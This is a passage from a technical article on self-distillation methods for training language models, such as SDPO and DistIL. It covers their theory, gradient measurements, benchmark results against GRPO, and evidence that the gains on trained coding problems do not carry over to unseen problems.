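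On LiveCodeBench, the combination clearly improved on SDPO for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but did slightly worse than SDPO for Qwen3-8B. A small model is less able to use feedback in its prompt, so its self-teacher is less reliable and the test result helps correct it. With the larger model, GRPO may reintroduce a problem that SDPO avoids, because a correct token in a failed program now gets an advantage of about −0.23 instead of one near zero.

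Other methods combine the two signals without averaging them. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) uses the test result to decide whether a token's probability should rise or fall, and the self-teacher to decide by how much. In a failed attempt, it would penalise the `+` more heavily than the tokens around it, but the self-teacher could not turn a penalty into a reward. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) applies GRPO to correct attempts and SDPO to failed ones for which the self-teacher has extra information. This avoids penalising the correct parts of those failed attempts as much as the rest.

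### The cost of re-scoring

The scoring pass that SDPO adds takes much less time than generating an attempt. A model generates a 500-token answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the previous ones. Once the answer exists, the model can compute the probabilities at all 500 positions in parallel. The self-teacher's prompt is longer than the student's, which adds some work, but generation still takes most of the time. *Self-Distilled RLVR*, which needs the same additional pass, describes it as negligible compared with generation.

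Hübotter and colleagues also measured only a small increase in the time per training step. They caution that the relative increase can be larger for small models with short answers, because generating those answers is quick. Having the self-teacher write new answers for the student to imitate would take more compute, because it doubles the number of answers to generate.

Keeping the teacher stable takes extra memory or compute. A moving average requires a second copy of the weights, which takes about 16 gigabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. The trust-region version requires another scoring pass with the initial weights, but no additional memory if the training setup already keeps those weights for another purpose.

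## When a better-informed teacher does not raise the student's reward

A model with feedback in its prompt solves more problems than the same model without it. Self-distillation moves the student's probabilities towards those of this better-informed self-teacher, so it seems the student should solve more problems too.

The self-teacher often earns more reward than the student, as it did in Hübotter and colleagues' LiveCodeBench experiments, but this doesn't guarantee that training towards it raises the student's reward. A student that copied the self-teacher perfectly would earn the same reward. However, the student can only approach the self-teacher through many small updates, and it may never match it because it has to answer without the feedback. The argument therefore holds only if each update raises the student's reward, and an update towards a better teacher can lower it.

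### A teacher for which the argument holds

Adhinarta and colleagues describe an optimal teacher for which distillation and reinforcement learning agree. Write π(y) for the student's probability of a complete answer y, and R(y) for its reward, which is 1 or 0. The optimal teacher is the student reweighted by reward:

π*(y) = π(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The positive number β sets how strongly the teacher favours correct answers, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the student passes 25% of the time and β is 1, each correct answer's probability is multiplied by 2.72 before rescaling. Z is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 2.72 = 1.43, and the teacher passes about 48% of the time.

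The proof compares gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Let ∇ log π(y) be the gradient of one answer's log-probability, and E the average over the student's answers. The policy gradient, which raises the mean reward fastest, is

g = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

Since the probabilities of all answers sum to 1, the average of ∇ log π(y) is zero, and any constant multiplied by it drops out. The gradient of the reverse KL is

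E[ log( π(y)/π*(y) ) · ∇ log π(y) ]

The logarithm equals log Z − R(y)/β by the definition of the optimal teacher. The constant log Z contributes nothing to the gradient, which is therefore −g/β. Training steps against the gradient of the loss, so it moves in the direction of g.

For forward KL, the gradient is −E[ exp(R(y)/β) · ∇ log π(y) ] / Z. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, exp(R/β) equals 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) · R. The constant 1 contributes nothing to the expectation, so the gradient is again a negative multiple of g. Both forms of distillation therefore move the weights in the same direction as the policy gradient and differ only in step size.

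This also explains why a token's change in probability could be a sensible reward. As β approaches zero, the optimal teacher becomes the student restricted to its correct answers. Bayes' rule then gives, for a token at any position:

teacher's probability / student's probability = chance of success after the token / chance of success before it

If writing `)` raises the chance of passing from 0.25 to 0.75, SDPO's advantage for it would be log 3, or 1.10.

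A real self-teacher can depart from this ideal. For example, if its prompt contains a solution that uses sorting, it may give very low probability to an equally correct solution that uses a dictionary.

The self-teacher's scores seem to follow success more closely on some tasks than on others. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* averaged the token scores over each attempt, then measured how often a random correct attempt scored above a random incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 81% to 92% for Qwen3-8B on biology questions, with the right answer in the self-teacher's prompt. It was 50.5% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The mathematics scores compared a helpful explanation with a misleading one, both written by another model, so the task was not the only difference.

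### How an update towards a better teacher can lower reward

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, work out what decides whether the reward rises. They analyse a natural-gradient step, an idealised update that limits how far the probabilities move instead of how far the weights move. For reverse KL, a small step of size η changes the mean reward by approximately

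−η · Cov( reward, log( student / teacher ) )

The covariance is taken over the student's answers. It is positive if answers that are more likely under the student than under the teacher tend to be good. The update then makes good answers less likely, and the mean reward falls. The teacher's own mean reward doesn't appear in the formula.

Three possible answers are enough to produce a failure. The numbers below are invented for illustration and differ from those in Agrawal and colleagues' proof. The last two columns show how fast each probability changes per unit of step size:

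| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | log(student/teacher) | Change, reverse KL | Change, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.30 | +0.26 | +0.45 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | +4.32 | −1.03 | −0.74 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.20 | 0.49 | −0.90 | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| Mean reward | | 0.425 | 0.505 | | −0.25 | +0.08 |

The teacher is better on average, but the covariance is about +0.25, so a small reverse-KL step lowers the student's reward. The teacher gives the mediocre answer almost no probability, so the reverse-KL penalty on that answer is very large. The probability it loses moves to the other answers. Each answer's share depends partly on how likely it already is, so the bad answer gains about three times as much as the excellent one.

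If the teacher stayed fixed and the student could represent any set of probabilities, repeated small steps would first lower the student's mean reward to about 0.35 and eventually raise it to the teacher's 0.505. The reward might never recover if training stopped early or the student could not fully copy the teacher.

This failure can happen without partial credit. Suppose a student assigns probability 0.05 to a correct sorting program, 0.45 to a correct dictionary program and 0.50 to a wrong program. With the sorting program in its prompt, the self-teacher assigns them 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, so its pass rate is 61%, compared with the student's 50%. A small reverse-KL step would still lower the student's pass rate, because the dictionary program would lose more probability than the sorting program would gain. The wrong program would become more likely, even though the self-teacher assigns it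 less probability than the student does. The `-` token in the earlier `range` example became more likely for the same reason.

Whether the mean reward rises or falls depends on the divergence. In the three-answer table, Jensen–Shannon would also lower it, but only at a rate of 0.02. Forward KL moves every probability straight towards the teacher's, so the mean reward rises at a rate of 0.08, exactly the difference between the teacher's mean reward and the student's. Agrawal and colleagues state their negative result for a broad family of divergences that includes forward KL, but by their own formula, forward KL is an exception.

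### Early tokens and what follows them

Their second objection is that SDPO ignores each token's influence on the rest of the attempt, a simplification described earlier. The equivalence proof for the optimal teacher doesn't make this simplification, because it uses the probabilities of complete answers.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the simplification can keep a student from improving. In their example, an answer has two tokens, each `a`, `b` or `c`. The student and teacher both give each first token a probability of 1/3. They also agree on the second token after `b` or `c`, but they disagree after `a`, where the student has too few adjustable weights to match the teacher.

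A token-by-token update does not change the first-token probabilities, because the student and teacher already match at that position. The full gradient also includes the effect of their disagreement after `a`, so it lowers the probability of `a` to 1/5 and raises that of `b` to 2/5. The reward is 1 whenever the first token is `b`, so the mean reward rises from 1/3 to 2/5.

This outcome depends on where the reward is placed. If `a` had earned the reward, the full gradient would have lowered the mean from 1/3 to 1/5. The teacher in the example earns 1/3, no more than the student does at the start. So the proof shows that local updates can miss an improvement, but not that avoiding later disagreement generally raises reward.

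### DistIL

Agrawal and colleagues propose a method called DistIL to address both objections. It adapts DAgger, an older form of imitation learning in which an expert gives guidance in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. DistIL replaces SDPO's loss with the forward cross-entropy between teacher and student. With q(i) for the teacher's probability of token i and π(i) for the student's, the loss at one position is

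−Σ q(i) · log π(i)

This cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. The update treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, so its immediate effect at each position is the same as with forward KL. The loss can also be estimated from tokens sampled from the teacher, so the teacher could be a human expert or a commercial model that returns only text.

The second part of the update lowers the probability of tokens that lead to high cross-entropy at later positions. The original formula sums the cross-entropy over those positions, which produced very large gradients on long answers and hurt performance. The working version averages it instead.

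Cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of disagreement, though. If the student and teacher both give `<` and `<=` a probability of 0.50 each, they agree completely, yet the cross-entropy is 0.69. DistIL may therefore discourage a good opening only because several continuations are reasonable after it.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for DistIL's loss, a small natural-gradient step raises the mean reward by about η times the teacher's lead. They assume that the student's weights can produce a change in the teacher's direction and that the distribution of situations is fixed, and they treat a complete answer as a single choice. In training, however, the teacher supplies probabilities for text the student wrote, and each update changes what the student writes next.

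Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, show why this matters. They prove that forward KL can lower the student's reward in a two-step task even when the teacher is better. An invented programming problem shows how. It has two possible approaches, a simple loop and a harder one using dynamic programming, and the self-teacher's prompt contains a dynamic-programming solution:

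| | Student | Self-teacher | Student moved a tenth of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses dynamic programming | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Succeeds with dynamic programming | 20% | 95% | 27.5% |
| Succeeds with the loop | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Overall success | 56% | 91.5% | 54.2% |

The student starts choosing the harder approach more often before it can use that approach reliably. DistIL's second part would counteract this, because the student and self-teacher disagree strongly after the dynamic-programming opening, but with these numbers it would cancel only about a tenth of the push towards that opening.

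Adding a reward term to the distillation loss doesn't guarantee that the update will raise reward either. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight on the distillation term, there is a task where the combined update still lowers reward. Their proof is for forward KL, so it doesn't directly cover the combination of SDPO and GRPO described earlier, but the two terms in that combination can conflict in the same way.

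Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested the effect of single tokens by replacing one token in each of 512 attempts at mathematics problems by Qwen3-1.7B. The replacement was the token that the self-teacher rated most likely, and the student then completed the answer. At the point of greatest disagreement, the swap changed 9.0% of attempts from wrong to right and 9.6% from right to wrong, a difference of about three attempts. At random positions, 8.6% improved and 8.0% got worse. Some of these changes may come from the new ending rather than the swapped token, but there was no sign that the self-teacher's choices helped this small student on average.

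AOPD uses the result of each attempt to estimate whether following the teacher helps the student. After a failure, for example, it penalises the student's tokens most where the teacher also favoured them, and it promotes the teacher's alternatives. Qwen3-8B reached 52.1% on AIME 2024 with AOPD and 41.7% with OPSD. But on a set of 50 biology questions, a four-billion-parameter model's score fell from 36% to 32% after training with AOPD.

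#### Results on science, code and mathematics

Agrawal and colleagues compared DistIL with SDPO and GRPO in three settings. For science questions, the self-teacher received the model's successful attempts. For code, it also received execution feedback. For mathematics, it received reference solutions to 738 very hard problems.

| Average accuracy | Model | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
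| Four sciences, after five hours | Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Four sciences, after five hours | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| Five mathematics tests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.8% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Five mathematics tests | Qwen3-8B | 66.4% | 67.3% | 68.0% |

With Qwen3-8B, DistIL beat SDPO by 8.4 points in physics but by less than one point in chemistry and materials science. In these runs, DistIL's learning rate was five times SDPO's and its teacher changed more slowly, so its lead can't all be credited to the new loss. On code, where the listed settings were otherwise the same, DistIL led by only 1.5 points, and the averages have no error bars.

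In mathematics, GRPO left both models at their original accuracy because they never solved a training problem. The mathematics runs also show the effects of DistIL's two changes most clearly, because the self-distillation methods shared their main training settings. SDPO and OPSD differed only in that SDPO used reverse KL and OPSD used forward KL. OPSD averaged 57.1% with the smaller model and 67.4% with the larger one, so changing the divergence added 1.0 and 0.1 points. DistIL added another 1.4 and 0.6 points, probably because it also gives tokens credit for what follows.

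A separate test on materials science supports the same conclusion. Removing the credit for later positions lowered accuracy and made it vary more during training. This conflicts with Hübotter and colleagues, who found that adding such credit to SDPO made no difference. The results may differ because SDPO has a different loss. DistIL's averaging over later positions may also have made the credit easier to learn from.

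### Measuring the direction of the updates

These proofs show that self-distillation can move a model the wrong way, but not how often it does. Adhinarta and colleagues measured the direction of the updates for real models. They ran each method from the original model with the learning rate set to zero, so the weights never changed, and averaged the gradients it produced. They compared this average with a reference, the GRPO gradient on held-out problems, which estimates the change to the weights that would most increase reward on problems outside the training set.

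The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A small enough step raises the held-out reward if the cosine is positive and lowers it if negative.

The mathematics experiments tested six versions of OPSD on each of four Qwen3 models. All 24 cosines were negative, between −0.205 and −0.067. The content of the self-teacher's prompt made little difference. For Qwen3-8B, with a self-teacher that wrote long reasoning before answering, the cosine was −0.160 with the correct reference solution and −0.157 with none. On Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the cosines were slightly positive but too small to distinguish from zero.

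For code, they divided the LiveCodeBench problems into two halves, computed the training gradients on one half and used the other for the reference:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

The error bars come from repeating the calculation with each of the four random seeds left out in turn. SDPO had a lower cosine than GRPO on all three models, but its direction clearly pointed away from the reference only on Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-14B, the uncertainty is too large to tell whether SDPO's direction helps or hurts.

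The cosines describe only the first step of training and are a poor guide to its final result. Olmo had the highest cosine under SDPO, yet it lost the most accuracy on held-out coding problems after 200 steps. OPSD raised Qwen3-8B's mathematics accuracy in some tests despite a negative cosine. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the update can point in a somewhat different direction from the gradient.

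SDPO's gradient was far more consistent across seeds than GRPO's. Adhinarta and colleagues divided the variance between seeds by the squared length of the average gradient. With four seeds, this ratio would be 0 for a perfectly consistent gradient and about 4 for pure noise. Across the three models, it was between 0.02 and 0.04 for SDPO and between 2.1 and 3.1 for GRPO. The reference gradient for Qwen3-14B had a ratio of 3.2, which helps explain the wide error bars for that model.

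Dense rewards thus provide the steady signal that motivates self-distillation. But SDPO's gradient is almost the same from seed to seed, so sampling more attempts would do little to change its direction. That direction is wrong on Qwen3-8B, where a larger batch would mainly make the gradient estimate more precise.

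## Results against outcome-only reinforcement learning

In the full training runs by Hübotter and colleagues, SDPO usually finished with higher accuracy than GRPO. Its lead was large on programming problems with test output, but smaller and less consistent on tasks that return only pass or fail.

### Science questions and tool use

The pass-or-fail experiments covered five tasks. Four were sets of multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science. In the fifth, the model read a software tool's documentation and wrote the call that would meet a user's request, such as fetching a random picture of an axolotl. Hübotter and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct, for up to five hours per run on four GPUs. The self-teacher's only extra information was a successful attempt from the same group.

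With the same settings for every task and model, SDPO averaged 70.2% after five hours and GRPO averaged 66.6%. A second comparison used the best settings for each combination of task and model. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached so far, averaged over 16 answers per validation question:

| Task | Model | Untrained | GRPO, 1 hour | SDPO, 1 hour | GRPO, 5 hours | SDPO, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
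| Chemistry | Qwen3 | 41.2% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 80.9% |
| Chemistry | Olmo3 | 22.8% | 53.1% | 68.0% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | Qwen3 | 59.2% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 80.6% |
| Physics | Olmo3 | 37.7% | 55.3% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 71.4% |
| Biology | Qwen3 | 30.8% | 35.1% | 50.6% | 59.9% | 56.8% |
| Biology | Olmo3 | 16.2% | 35.6% | 48.0% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | Qwen3 | 58.9% | 74.3% | 72.1% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
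| Materials science | Olmo3 | 36.7% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| Tool use | Qwen3 | 57.5% | 61.7% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Tool use | Olmo3 | 39.3% | 56.4% | 57.3% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

SDPO averages 71.1% at five hours and GRPO averages 68.4%, so separate tuning narrows SDPO's lead from 3.6 points to 2.7. Most of that lead comes from chemistry and physics, where SDPO won by 6 to 12 points. GRPO won in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo3. The remaining differences are about one point or less, and the results have no error bars.

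SDPO was often faster as well. With Olmo3 in chemistry, it took 50 minutes to match the accuracy that GRPO reached in five hours. In biology, SDPO was more than 12 points ahead after one hour with both models, but GRPO had overtaken it by the fifth hour.

The comparison favoured each method in some respects. GRPO made four weight updates from each batch of attempts, while SDPO made one. When GRPO was also limited to one, its average at five hours was only 65.4%. Hübotter and colleagues searched over eight combinations of settings for SDPO and four for GRPO, and chose the settings by validation accuracy, the same measure they reported. This gives a small advantage to SDPO, which had more combinations.

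Reporting the highest accuracy so far also hides any later decline. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* reports such a decline in a repeat comparison of the methods. SDPO led in chemistry after one hour, but its tool-use accuracy fell substantially as training continued. The paper's method, which sends correct attempts to GRPO and suitable failed ones to SDPO, remained stable on tool use and ended at 71.2%.

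*I-SDPO* reports a similar pattern. Training reward rose faster at first for the methods that used self-distillation, but a mixture with GRPO had higher final accuracy than SDPO alone. The suggested explanation is that a self-teacher helps most while successes are rare. Once groups contain both successes and failures, GRPO can compare real test results without relying on the self-teacher's less reliable judgement. This explanation fits the biology results but not the chemistry results, where SDPO was still well ahead after five hours.

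#### Shorter answers

SDPO also produced much shorter answers than GRPO. Across the five tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 256 tokens per answer after SDPO and 821 after GRPO, while Olmo3 averaged 344 and 1,095. The largest difference was in chemistry with Olmo3, where SDPO's answers were 11 times shorter than GRPO's and more accurate.

One example is a question about how a drug-like molecule divides between octanol and water. After 50 steps of GRPO, Qwen3-8B wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times and the same calculation four times, and chose the wrong option. After 50 steps of SDPO, it wrote 764 tokens and chose the right one. In the shorter answer, the model weighed the molecule's water-attracting and water-repelling parts, gave a typical range, and picked an option inside it, without calculating the value.

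Hübotter and colleagues suggest that training can remove filler because each token gets its own advantage. GRPO instead rewards every token of a successful attempt, including each "Wait". But the self-teacher also has a solution in its prompt and little left to work out, so by copying it the student may learn to skip reasoning that it sometimes needs. Shorter reasoning does hurt performance in some other settings.

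The shorter answers probably contributed to SDPO's speed, because a model that writes a third as many tokens can complete more training steps in five hours.

### Programming problems with test output

In the main coding experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6, which date from February to May 2025. During training, each attempt ran against a random half of the problem's tests, which supplied both the result and the feedback. The final evaluation used all the tests, including the half from training.

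The final accuracy therefore measures performance on held-out tests for problems the model saw in training. A program that handles only the training tests should fail the evaluation, but a model could still do well by memorising a correct solution. It had about 156 attempts at each problem in which to learn one, since 80 steps were run with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each.

Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training. After 80 steps, the results over three runs were:

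| Method | Final accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% ± 0.8 | 38.2% |
| GRPO on high-entropy tokens only | 37.8% ± 2.2 | 35.9% |
| GSPO | 40.1% ± 2.3 | 37.7% |
| CISPO | 41.2% ± 1.8 | 37.8% |
| SDPO | 48.8% ± 0.6 | 43.8% |

The second method trains only on tokens where the model is uncertain. GSPO and CISPO change how GRPO limits large updates. None of these changes improved on GRPO, but SDPO beat it by 7.6 points, far more than the variation between runs. SDPO also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

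Most of this lead seems to come from test output, since SDPO with successful attempts alone reached only 42.6% in the earlier comparison of prompts. SDPO's lead over GRPO was also largest on medium and hard problems, where successful attempts are rarer.

Hübotter and colleagues also compared the trained Qwen3-8B with two of Anthropic's 2025 models on the public leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 (40.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (39.7%). Much stronger models have since replaced both. Even at the time, the comparison was weak evidence about general programming ability, because Qwen3-8B had trained on these problems.

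#### Larger models gain more

SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. Among the Qwen3 models, the lead was small at 0.6 billion parameters and much larger at eight billion. With the older Qwen2.5-Instruct models, SDPO beat GRPO at seven billion parameters but lost to it at 1.5 billion. This is likely because small models are less reliable self-teachers.

It is possible to estimate the benefit before training by having the self-teacher write its own answers and measuring how far its accuracy exceeds the student's. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, compared this initial gap with the student's improvement after 50 training steps on LiveCodeBench. They tried six kinds of self-teacher prompt with Qwen3-8B, including one with no extra information, one with test output, and one with both test output and a successful attempt.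 In percentage points, the best-fitting line was

improvement = 1.49 × initial gap − 0.3

A 10-point lead for the self-teacher would predict a gain of about 14.6 points for the student. The line explained 95% of the variation between the six prompts. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the slope was only 0.66, so the same lead would predict a gain of about seven points. The reported statistics imply that the Olmo line was fitted to three prompts.

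He and colleagues also used one kind of prompt with four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The slope was 1.51, close to the slope for different prompts. This supports the idea that larger models gain more because feedback helps them more, although it is based on only four points. The result concerns improvement under self-distillation and does not predict whether GRPO would do better.

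He and colleagues measured the gap with the sampling settings used in training and the improvement with those used in validation. The two numbers are therefore not directly comparable, so a slope above 1 does not necessarily mean that the student overtakes its initial teacher.

The rule would have failed in the earlier comparison of prompts, where adding test output to successful attempts barely changed the self-teacher's accuracy but raised the student's by 5.7 points. He and colleagues did not test successful attempts without test output. Measuring the initial gap takes little compute and can rule out a prompt that doesn't help the self-teacher, but it can miss differences in how many failed attempts come with useful information.

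### Effects on other abilities

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, a problem called forgetting. After the coding runs, Hübotter and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B for forgetting on three unrelated benchmarks. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise format instructions, and MMLU-Pro covers knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. In ArenaHard-v2, a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, with separate scores for hard prompts and creative writing.

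| | Untrained | Fine-tuning on self-teacher | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (trained) | 27.9 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Average without LiveCodeBench | 43.5 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 42.4 |

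SDPO lost 1.1 points on average and GRPO lost 1.7. SDPO learned more on the coding task without forgetting more, but the difference between the averages is small and has no error bars. The creative-writing score fell by about a fifth after SDPO training.

The fine-tuning column shows results for a simpler way to use the same self-teacher. Hübotter and colleagues had the initial model write new answers with feedback in its prompt, then trained the student to reproduce the successful ones. This method used twice as many generated answers per step as SDPO. The student reached 42.7%, slightly above GRPO but 6.1 points below SDPO, and had the largest average drop on the other benchmarks.

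Fine-tuning on only the self-teacher's successful answers gave the student an accuracy almost equal to the initial self-teacher's, which suggests that the student learned what that teacher could do but didn't improve further. SDPO achieved higher accuracy even with frozen teacher weights, probably because it continued to review the student's new attempts, while fine-tuning never corrected the student's mistakes.

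### Training on a single hard problem

SDPO can also train a model on a single problem until the model solves it, a form of test-time training in which the weights change during the task. GRPO doesn't help here because it makes no update until an attempt succeeds, which ends the search.

Hübotter and colleagues measured success with discovery@k, the probability that a method finds at least one correct answer within k attempts. They compared three methods on LiveCodeBench problems:

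- **Repeated sampling:** Qwen3-8B makes independent attempts with unchanged weights and no feedback.
- **Multi-turn prompting:** the weights stay the same, but the prompt contains the feedback from earlier attempts.
- **SDPO:** the model makes 16 attempts at a time, and each batch of feedback changes its weights.

On each of the 19 hard problems, 64 independent attempts had less than a 50% chance of producing a solution. On nine of them, classed as very hard, the chance was below 3%. The set included only problems that at least one method eventually solved, so the results don't show how often SDPO would solve an arbitrary hard problem.

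| Solved within 2,750 attempts | Repeated sampling | Multi-turn prompting | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 hard problems | 72.3% | 68.4% | 78% |
| Nine very hard problems | 41.5% | 35.6% | 53.2% |

SDPO made progress on the very hard problems even though the initial self-teacher solved none of them. Each update needs only a useful correction to part of an attempt, and the model then makes different attempts and gets different feedback.

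Multi-turn prompting also had access to feedback, but the prompt could hold only 32,000 tokens of it. On the very hard problems, the prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts, and the oldest feedback was then dropped. SDPO has no such limit because it stores the effect of the feedback in the weights. Hübotter and colleagues suggest this as a reason multi-turn prompting fell behind at large budgets.

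#### How strong the evidence is

The reported percentages make the comparison with repeated sampling look more certain than it is. Hübotter and colleagues estimated that method's results from 2,944 attempts at each problem. Their averages imply exactly one success on each of four very hard problems and none on the other five. If one attempt in 2,944 succeeds, a random selection of 2,750 includes it with probability 2,750/2,944, or 93.4%. Averaging 93.4% for four problems with zero for the other five gives the reported 41.5%. One success on a fifth problem would have raised the figure to 51.9%, almost level with SDPO.

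The other two methods each had five runs per problem, or 45 runs on the very hard set. SDPO succeeded in about 24 of these and multi-turn prompting in 16. This is better evidence of an advantage, but it comes from only nine problems.

SDPO's savings also depend on how they are measured. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the alternatives to reach a 22% chance of success on the very hard problems. Across all 19 problems, however, it averaged 894 attempts before the first success, only 22% fewer than the 1,145 for repeated sampling, counting unsuccessful searches as 2,750 attempts. On one problem, SDPO needed 24 attempts on average and repeated sampling needed 327, but on eight of the 19, SDPO needed more than repeated sampling.

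SDPO's runs varied widely on the only problem that neither alternative solved. Its earliest solution came on attempt 321, after 20 weight updates, but its average over five runs was 1,987 attempts.

Counting attempts also leaves out the compute needed to score them again and update the weights. Repeated sampling can make all its attempts in parallel, while SDPO has to wait for feedback on each batch of attempts before starting the next. Drawing more samples may therefore be quicker for a problem that ordinary sampling has a realistic chance of solving.

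### Use in a commercial coding model

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a large training run that used a related form of self-distillation. The resulting model is a coding agent released in May 2026 and built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Its attempts can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, which makes credit assignment especially hard.

Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a tool which doesn't exist. The model gets a "Tool not found" error, then makes hundreds of valid calls and may still finish the task, so the mistake hardly affects the reward. The training procedure corrects it in three steps:

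1. Insert a short hint into the context just before the mistake, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools.
2. Compute the model's probabilities for that turn with the hint and without it.
3. Train the version without the hint to match the other, using a KL loss on that turn only.

The hint lowers the probability of the missing tool and raises that of valid ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside this correction, with a reward for the whole attempt. The same model is both student and teacher, as in SDPO, but the correction applies to one chosen turn instead of every position. This should avoid many of the incidental differences that appear when a self-teacher compares an entire attempt with another solution. However, the method requires a way to find the faulty turn and write a suitable hint, and Cursor does not describe how it does either.

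Cursor applied the method to several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication. In a conference talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson likewise described textual feedback as a way to identify which decision in a long attempt needs to change. Neither account gives results with and without the method. Composer 2.5 also trained on harder problems and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so readers cannot tell from its overall improvement how much self-distillation contributed.

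Cursor trained its next major model jointly with SpaceXAI on a broader mix of data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes reinforcement learning on difficult problems in realistic environments, but does not mention textual feedback or self-distillation. Public sources therefore show that Cursor used the method in Composer 2.5, but not whether it kept the method for the larger model.

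## Do the gains carry over to new problems?

SDPO's lead over GRPO on LiveCodeBench came from problems the model had trained on, and a model can score higher on such problems without getting better at new ones. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and one training test expects 15 for n = 5. The model could learn to write a program that returns 15 whenever n is 5, learn a correct program for this problem alone, or become better at programming in general, which is usually what a trainer wants.

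All three count as successes when scored on the training tests. Unseen tests of the same problem reveal the first, because a program that only handles n = 5 fails when n is 6. Distinguishing the second from the third requires unseen problems, and the LiveCodeBench experiment by Hübotter and colleagues included none.

### LiveCodeBench split by problem

In October 2026, Adhinarta and colleagues divided the 131 problems into two halves and trained on only one. They kept the original prompts, feedback and main settings, and ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps with four seeds on each of three models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

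| Model | SDPO, training tests | SDPO, unseen tests of trained problems | SDPO, unseen problems | GRPO, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Training with SDPO did not help the models on problems they had not been trained on. On unseen tests of the trained problems, however, SDPO kept 76% to 91% of its gain and GRPO kept 81% to 103%, so the models had not just fitted their programs to the visible tests. Adhinarta and colleagues point out that all the tests of a problem check the same specification, so a program that passes half of them is usually correct.

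The held-out half contains only about 65 problems, so one problem is worth about 1.5 points. SDPO's drops on the Qwen3 models equal less than two problems and could be noise, while its drop on Olmo equals six or seven. The gap between the methods is better evidence than either method's change in score alone. GRPO finished ahead of SDPO on unseen problems with all three models, by about 5 to 13 points.

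The training half was equally small. Over 200 steps, each model made about 780 attempts at every training problem, five times as many as in the original experiment. That much repetition encourages memorisation. GRPO repeated the problems just as often and still improved on unseen ones, but the experiment doesn't show how SDPO would do if trained on thousands of different problems.

### Why the original result still stands

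The scores for Qwen3-8B at two points in training show how the two experiments fit together:

| Scored on | SDPO, step 80 | GRPO, step 80 | SDPO, step 200 | GRPO, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tests | 48.6% | 43.8% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| Unseen tests of trained problems | 44.1% | 41.2% | 44.0% | 46.2% |
| Unseen problems | 30.1% | 33.3% | about 28% | 34.3% |

Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods at step 80 on problems from the training set and found SDPO ahead. Adhinarta and colleagues found the same on all three models. The original result is correct about how quickly a model learns a given set of problems.

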